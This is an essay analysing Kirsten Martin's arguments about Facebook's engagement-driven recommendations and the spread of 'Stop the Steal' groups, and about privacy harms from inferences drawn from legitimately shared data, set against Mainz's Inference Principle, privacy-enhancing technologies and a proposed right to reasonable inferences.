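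The report also complicates the title of Martin's case. In groups using the "Stop the Steal" slogan, invitations from other users brought in 67 percent of new members, and 0.3 percent of the inviters sent 30 percent of the invitations. Facebook's recommendations could have contributed to the remaining third, but they were not the main route in. They may have mattered more elsewhere. Senator Ed Markey, quoted in Next TV's *Sen. Ed Markey*, said Facebook's own research had found that its recommendation tools were responsible for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups.

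Facebook also designed the invitation tool and set its limits, so the company would still bear responsibility if invitations caused most of the groups' growth. But in that case the evidence suggests a problem with features that help groups grow quickly, and changing the recommendation algorithm alone would not have stopped the groups.

### Very active users and the overruled engineers

Martin's clearest example of a choice Facebook made is its promotion of "super users", people who post constantly. Measuring engagement, or how much users click, comment, share and stay, gives these people extra weight. Media Matters, an advocacy site summarising reporting by The Wall Street Journal, explains that someone who interacts with 1,500 posts has more influence on the algorithms than someone who interacts with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average, and some behaved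 as if several people were running them in shifts.

Facebook's engineers proposed a correction, and Martin says the policy department overruled them because it feared losing engagement and being accused of political bias. She probably means a plan called "Sparing Sharing". In the Journal's account, quoted by Media Matters, the plan would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. It would have affected the far right and far left most and given users in the middle more influence. Policy head Joel Kaplan and other executives resisted it.

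The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Some of the proposed changes would have affected conservative users and publishers more than others, at a time when the right was accusing Facebook of bias. The internal memo *Political Influences on Content Policy* describes a wider pattern in which the policy and communications teams give input on algorithm design and "often block changes" that could harm powerful political actors.

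These accounts support Martin's claim that managers stopped or weakened the engineers' proposals, but they suggest that engagement was only one of the motives. *Facebook Likes Extreme Content* dates the internal research on superusers to 2016–2018, well before the election, and reports that management rejected some reforms and weakened others. These decisions were therefore part of the normal running of Facebook's feed, separate from the removal of emergency measures in late 2020.

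### Engagement as a value judgement

Martin argues that choosing to optimise recommendations for engagement is a value judgement, and that the company is responsible for it. She rejects the common views that technology is a neutral tool, so only its users are to blame for harm, and that it develops by itself. Under either view, the company that designed the system has no responsibility.

She also denies that engagement measures what people want. She says people look at a train wreck but do not want to see one all the time, and that a platform with no moderation drives them away. This gives Facebook a commercial reason to limit the worst material, but that reason protects only users who might leave. It does little for people harmed by what other users read there.

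Any other measure would involve a value judgement too. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and a feed that rewards accuracy needs someone to decide what is accurate. So Martin's claim establishes who must justify the measure, but showing that engagement was a bad choice requires evidence of what it promoted and what Facebook could have done instead.

Some of that evidence comes from Facebook's own staff. In a 2019 test described by Michigan Public, an employee created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother who followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days Facebook was recommending more partisan groups, and within a week it recommended a page promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. The test used only one account, so it doesn't show how often the system made such recommendations. According to an internal presentation from August 2020, 70 of the 100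 most active US political groups had so much hate, misinformation and other rule-breaking that Facebook's systems were not supposed to recommend them.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist studied "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of shares from users they may not know, and estimated that limiting them would cut political misinformation in links by 25 percent and in photos by half. Some staff wanted to make the limit permanent. Facebook used it only sparingly because, its spokesman said, it reduced harmless and positive posts as much as inflammatory ones.

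That is a serious objection to the limit, and the estimate does not include how many harmless posts the limit would have suppressed. But the objection supports Martin's main point, because Facebook was weighing the reach of ordinary posts against the spread of misinformation, and no algorithm could determine which mattered more.

Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion about very active users. The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* summarises an analysis by Hindman, Lubin and Davis, published in The Atlantic in 2022. Of 219 such accounts, 68 percent spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on their enemies, and most of those did more than one. Facebook replied that it ranks posts by what it predicts each person wants to see, "not what the most active users do." Both descriptions could be true, because if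 Facebook learns what people want from their clicks and comments, the people who click and comment most supply most of the data.

These figures describe what circulated on Facebook or what it recommended. They do not show how the feed changed users' beliefs, or how many people would have stayed away from the Capitol if Facebook had ranked posts differently. They are good evidence that Facebook knew of problems with its measure and had alternatives, which is enough to make it answerable for the design, but much weaker evidence that the design caused the riot.

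### Whether Facebook manipulated its users

The Facebook case mostly falls outside Martin's own definition of targeted manipulation, which requires covertness, diverging interests and the use of a specific person's vulnerability. In the 2022 article, she also excludes addictive design and any nudge that is not tailored to one person.

Facebook personalizes its recommendations, users rarely know why they see a particular group, and their interests can diverge from the company's. But a system can rank posts by likely clicks without identifying anyone's weaknesses. Facebook led the fictional Carol towards QAnon based on ordinary political interests, and nothing in her profile marked her as lonely, frightened or easily misled.

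A recommendation system could still exploit a weakness without anyone at the company identifying it. If a man clicks on conspiracy theories mainly when he can't sleep, a system trained on his clicks might show him more of them at three in the morning. This would affect him much as if an advertiser had inferred his insomnia and used it. Whether this counts as targeted manipulation depends on whether a firm has to know about a vulnerability to use it. Martin writes that covertness suggests an intention to hijack a decision, which fits the advertiser better than the feed. If intention is necessary, Facebook could avoid the charge of manipulation by never looking at what its system had learned, but it would still be responsible for choosing engagement as the measure.

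## Whether inferences from legitimately collected data wrong people

Facebook trained its feed on clicks and comments that users made freely, and many other predictive models also start from legitimately collected data. Suppose Ana installs a free sleep-tracking app and lets it record her sleep. The company behind the app infers from her broken sleep that she is probably depressed. It also owns a life insurer, which could use the inference to raise her premium. Ana gave the company the recordings willingly, so it is not obvious how the company wrongs her by inferring something more from them.

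### Why disclosure once looked harmless

If privacy means concealment, Ana has no complaint, because she concealed nothing from the app. As Martin argues in the 2022 article, Posner and Stigler's case for that view relied on assumptions about firms that no longer hold. But some of those assumptions have failed more than others.

The assumption that data is expensive to collect and store now holds least well. Stigler, who was worried about the government, remarked in 1980 that an official in 1860 could not have learned a randomly chosen citizen's income without leaving Washington, but that Social Security and tax files had since made this possible. Today a free app can record Ana's sleep every night.

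The assumption that firms would ignore irrelevant facts has failed in a less obvious way. Posner saw no solid reason to doubt that people would give a criminal record or a history of mental illness the appropriate weight. By appropriate he meant efficient, and he expected the weight often to be slight. A predictive model may well find efficient weights better than a person would. But those weights are efficient for the insurer, and the weight given to Ana's sleep could be large.

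Companies that deal with users directly still face some market penalty for prying, which data traffickers escape. Ana can delete an app that offends her, so its owner risks losing a user, though she would find it hard to leave a platform with no serious rival.

Economists themselves have also revised the theory. Martin cites Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz, who found in 2006 that privacy can be efficient even if nobody values it for its own sake, and that an effective policy may need to ban some uses of data instead of giving people control over it. For example, if insurers could predict every illness, people at high risk could not afford cover, and nobody could insure against turning out to be one of them. But Martin also cites work in which consumers benefit from personalised prices when they control what they disclose, so economic theory does not always support less sharing.

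Martin makes a related objection to experiments that price privacy by asking what people would pay to keep a fact hidden, or accept as payment to reveal it. Both amounts are prices for concealment. Ana might pay nothing to hide her sleep patterns from an app she chose to track them, and still care a great deal whether her insurer learns about them.

### The honeypot problem

In the essay on platforms, Martin describes a platform as a company that creates a market for others, as eBay does for buyers and sellers. A platform's rules about data are part of what it offers, so platforms with competitors can compete on privacy. A dominant platform can write rules that benefit itself at its users' expense. Martin thinks courts and antitrust scholars have overlooked this because they rely on two "privacy shortcuts", which define privacy as concealment or as protection from intrusion.

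A honeypot begins when a company gives up profit to draw people in with an attractive service that is cheap or free. People share data to use it. The company then uses the concealment shortcut, arguing that people have no privacy interest in what they have shared. The better and cheaper the service, the easier it is to claim that users traded their privacy for it.

The company still has to justify using the data in another business, and it relies on the idea that privacy means protection from intrusion. By this definition, a company respects privacy if it keeps unwanted third parties away from the data, so it can use Ana's recordings to set her premium because her insurer and her app belong to the same company.

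The two shortcuts conflict. If Ana lost every privacy interest by sharing her data, she has none left for the company to protect from outsiders. But a company can appeal to concealment against its users and to intrusion when it shuts out rivals in the name of privacy.

Martin criticises the ruling in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a US appeals court upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ keep collecting public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ used the profiles to predict which employees might leave, and sold the predictions to employers. Martin thinks the ruling overrode users' privacy interests in the name of competition. LinkedIn's commercial reason for excluding hiQ does not make hiQ's use of the profiles acceptable to the people who wrote them. Someone who updates her profile to find a better job does not expect another company to use it to warn her employer that she might leave.

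Under contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the context in which people shared it, so both steps fail. Ana shared her sleep data to get advice about sleep, and the norms of that exchange still apply after she has disclosed it. Those norms also cover how the company uses the data, so keeping it from outsiders is not enough. Using it to price life insurance violates them because it does nothing for her sleep. The company could still infer that she has a breathing disorder and tell her, so Martin's position allows many inferences, including sensitive ones.

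The weak point is that Martin lets each platform declare its own context. If the company described Ana's app as a "wellness and financial security" service, insurance would seem to be part of its purpose. To prevent this, the norms have to come partly from outside the company, such as from the expectations of people who use sleep trackers.

Martin also discusses Woodrow Hartzog's "chain-link confidentiality", in which contracts would pass the original duties on to everyone who later received the data. Applying these contracts would be easier than settling a dispute about norms. But the approach is designed for transfers between companies, so it would help Ana less when one company owns both businesses.

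### *No Cookies For You!* and its vignette studies

In *No Cookies For You!*, Martin and colleagues examine three principles behind the techniques that large technology companies call "privacy-enhancing":

- limit third parties' access to personal data
- use inferences, and minimise the use and retention of raw data
- make sure personal data never leaves the user's device

They object that a technique can achieve these goals without addressing the behaviour that violates privacy.

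Ana's company could comply with all of them. It gives nothing to third parties, and it could run its model on her phone and have the app choose which insurance offer to show her. Her data would never leave the device, but the company would still be using her depression to decide what she pays.

The amount of data a company keeps is a poor measure of how much it could harm Ana. She benefits if it deletes hundreds of nights of audio and keeps only the inference "probably depressed," because the recordings could reveal conversations and visitors, and a thief could steal them. But that inference is what the insurer wants, and probably what Ana least wants it to have.

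Deleting the recordings can even leave Ana worse off. If a neighbour's dog kept waking her, the audio would show that the inference was wrong. Without the recordings, she has little evidence to contest the label, and the company cannot check it.

Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* that the law protects some types of data, such as medical records, but that most inferences have even less protection than data. In the United States, health-privacy rules cover a diagnosis in a doctor's files but often not the same conclusion in an app's database.

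Martin and colleagues tested the principles in a series of factorial vignette studies. If the second principle matched people's expectations, keeping only inferences should make a practice clearly more acceptable to them. They found "a surprising gap" between the industry's principles and what users expect. They conclude that anyone building a privacy-enhancing system must first adopt a meaningful conception of privacy.

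Other surveys, including Martin and Nissenbaum's earlier survey of 569 people, support the idea that use matters. TechREG Chronicle's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Adtech and Consumers Perceived Privacy Violations* (2024) reports that people's sense of violation depends less on the technical details of sharing than on how they expect companies to use the data and how specific the outcome will be to them. A company that targets large groups might therefore upset people less than one that targets individuals.

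The *TechREG Chronicle* article suggests that educating consumers could help close the gap between technical definitions of privacy and people's perceptions. Education would help people who misunderstand a technique, but it would not help Ana, who can understand that her data stays on her phone and still object to the premium.

Expectations may also differ between countries. Vitak and colleagues (2023) ran a vignette survey in the United States and the Netherlands with five factors, including the inferences a company drew from the data. They found both shared concerns and national differences.

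Surveys of expectations cannot settle whether a practice is wrong. Most people might accept a practice that harms a minority, or object to one that saves lives. Contextual integrity allows for this. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) explains that a flow that departs from the norms is only a prima facie violation, and that further analysis is needed to determine whether it serves the values and purposes of the context. A hospital's report of an infection to a health authority might pass that analysis even if the patient did not expect it, but raising Ana's premium because of her sleep probably would not.

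Respondents also learn from the vignettes what a company infers. Real users seldom know this, and might keep using an app that they would condemn in a survey. Informing respondents is partly an advantage for a moral argument, because an informed person's judgement is better evidence of what people would agree to than an uninformed person's silence.

### The end of Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google's attempt to replace third-party cookies shows how the industry's principles worked in practice. Its first plan, FLoC, would have grouped people by browsing history and shown them advertisements chosen for their group. Google dropped it for Topics, in which the browser inferred a person's interests and stored them on the device. In *Google Ad Topics Another Cog in the Surveillance Advertising Machine*, the privacy group EPIC objected to surveillance advertising partly because it enables predatory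 and discriminatory targeting. Storing inferences on the device does not prevent such targeting.

According to The National Law Review, Google dismantled most of the Privacy Sandbox in October 2025, after six years of work, having already decided to keep third-party cookies. In December 2024 it had reversed its ban on fingerprinting in its advertising products (Georgetown Law, 2026). Fingerprinting identifies a device by its combination of settings, such as screen size and fonts, and users cannot delete a fingerprint as they can a cookie. Google had once called the practice a subversion of user choice.

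Martin and colleagues argued that limiting third parties was not enough. They did not argue that it was useless, so Google's reversal does not vindicate them. Their criticism also applies well beyond Google. *The 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) warns that policy could come to emphasise technical protections against identifying people and fail to consider privacy harms fully. Such protections would not help Ana, because her insurer has to know who she is in order to insure her.

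### Mainz's Inference Principle

The philosopher Jakob Mainz would say that the company has not violated Ana's right to privacy, provided it obtained her recordings legitimately. Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy, a claim he calls the Inference Principle.

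In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing, which Smith did not realise he was revealing. In another, Jones keeps boring his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that people with that truck usually vote Republican. Jones wanted to keep his politics secret, but Mainz thinks neither Tom nor Tim has violated anyone's privacy.

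Mainz supports this with an idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps. Similarly, if Tim learned about the truck and the voting patterns legitimately, it is hard to see how his inference could wrong anyone. Mainz adds that having a thought does not seem to violate anyone's rights. He quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people can violate a man's privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him."

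Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree, arguing that people give up their right to privacy only over what they intend to make public. In their example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to promote research, unaware that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violated her privacy by making the inference as well as by publicising it.

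Mainz replies that people can waive a right without intending to, because consent may depend on what they communicate. He also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view has absurd consequences. If Tim already knew how truck owners vote, and could not help inferring how Jones votes, he would have to cover his ears whenever Jones mentioned his truck, and he might have a duty to avoid taking a logic course.

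This is a good argument about neighbours but a weaker one about companies. A company infers something about Ana's sleep only because someone decides to build a model, run it on her recordings and store the result. A rule against doing this would regulate actions rather than thoughts, and nobody would have to cover their ears to follow it. Mainz's truck example involves a computer, but Tim also chooses to run the calculation, so the example assumes that this step is innocent.

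Another objection, from Lauritz Munch, is that there is no good reason to distinguish between learning a fact about someone with an X-ray device and learning it by statistical inference. Mainz leaves a full reply for elsewhere, but suggests that the inference is acceptable if the information behind it was legitimate. That explains the difference between the two cases only to people who already accept his principle.

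Mainz also considers inferences about people who supplied no data. For example, Facebook might use friends' posts to infer the politics of someone who has no account. He does not think this violates her privacy, because people constantly draw such conclusions about each other offline. But he concedes that Facebook learned who her friends were in a questionable way, by importing users' contacts, and that this might make the inference illegitimate.

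### How far Martin and Mainz disagree

Mainz's principle concerns only the right to privacy, and he accepts that companies may use inferences in wrongful ways. He mentions manipulative political advertising as a possible example. He could therefore agree that an insurer wrongs Ana if it covertly exploits her depression to sell her a bad policy. His principle also doesn't answer Martin's objections to mislabelling and arbitrary power, since they do not depend on a privacy violation.

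Her proposal to regulate firms that are in a position to manipulate people is also compatible with his principle. A state can require people to lock up their guns without claiming that owning a gun wrongs anyone. Similarly, it could audit companies that know people's weaknesses even if acquiring that knowledge violated no one's rights.

Martin and Mainz would probably disagree if Ana's company inferred that she was depressed, stored the inference and never used it. For Mainz, her right to privacy would be intact. Martin holds that storing data, like using it, is appropriate when it furthers the platform's context, and a secret file on Ana's mental health would not help her sleep. Mainz leaves open what makes the original collection legitimate, so he could accept Nissenbaum's norms as the test for that, but he could not let them restrict what the company infers afterwards.

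Someone who borrows a car to go shopping obtains it legitimately, but does wrong by driving it across the country. Similarly, if Ana shared her recordings for a specific purpose, the company's right to have them does not settle what it may do with them, including whether it may run a model on them.

In a footnote that narrows the disagreement further, Mainz considers a version of the dialysis case in which Tom asks for the information knowing what he can infer from it, and knowing that Smith does not know this and would object. Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. Many companies, especially those that operate honeypots, are in much the same position as this Tom, because they collect data to draw inferences that their users do not foresee.

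Mainz partly answers this in another footnote, where he says that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But people can know this without knowing what a company will infer. Ana may expect the app to infer that she sleeps badly without suspecting that it can tell an insurer about her mental health.

Martin makes the points behind this reply in separate works. The 2022 article claims that people keep privacy expectations after disclosure, and the honeypot essay claims that using data outside its context breaches those expectations. *No Cookies For You!* rejects the idea that replacing raw data with inferences is enough, and the paper on predatory predictions describes wrongs that do not depend on how a firm got its data. The combined answer to Mainz is a reconstruction, as is the claim that an unused inference could wrong someone. Martin's direct criticisms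 are mostly of the use of inferences and the power they give firms.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made a more specific proposal in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) for "high-risk" inferences, which damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but still influence important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

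Ana's insurer might show that poor sleep reliably predicts depression and that depression affects its costs. It would still have to defend using recordings from a sleep app to set a premium, and Martin's argument about context would apply to that use. Selling casinos a list of likely gambling addicts would be indefensible because of its purpose, however accurate the list.

Mainz, by contrast, concludes that if legislators want the law to track morality, privacy and data protection laws should probably not cover inferences from legitimately obtained information. This goes further than his argument supports, because he has argued only that such inferences do not violate one right, and data protection law can also protect people from errors and unfair decisions. In his examples, he stipulates that the inference is correct, whereas the right Wachter and Mittelstadt propose is partly a remedy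 for incorrect inferences.

Their proposal also relies more than Martin's audits on the affected person to act. A company would have to justify its inferences in advance, as Martin wants firms to justify their predictions, but people can challenge an inference later only if they know it exists. If the insurer tells Ana how it set her premium, she can contest it. She is much less likely to contest an advertisement that appears after a bad night, which is why Martin would have auditors examine the company without waiting for her to complain.
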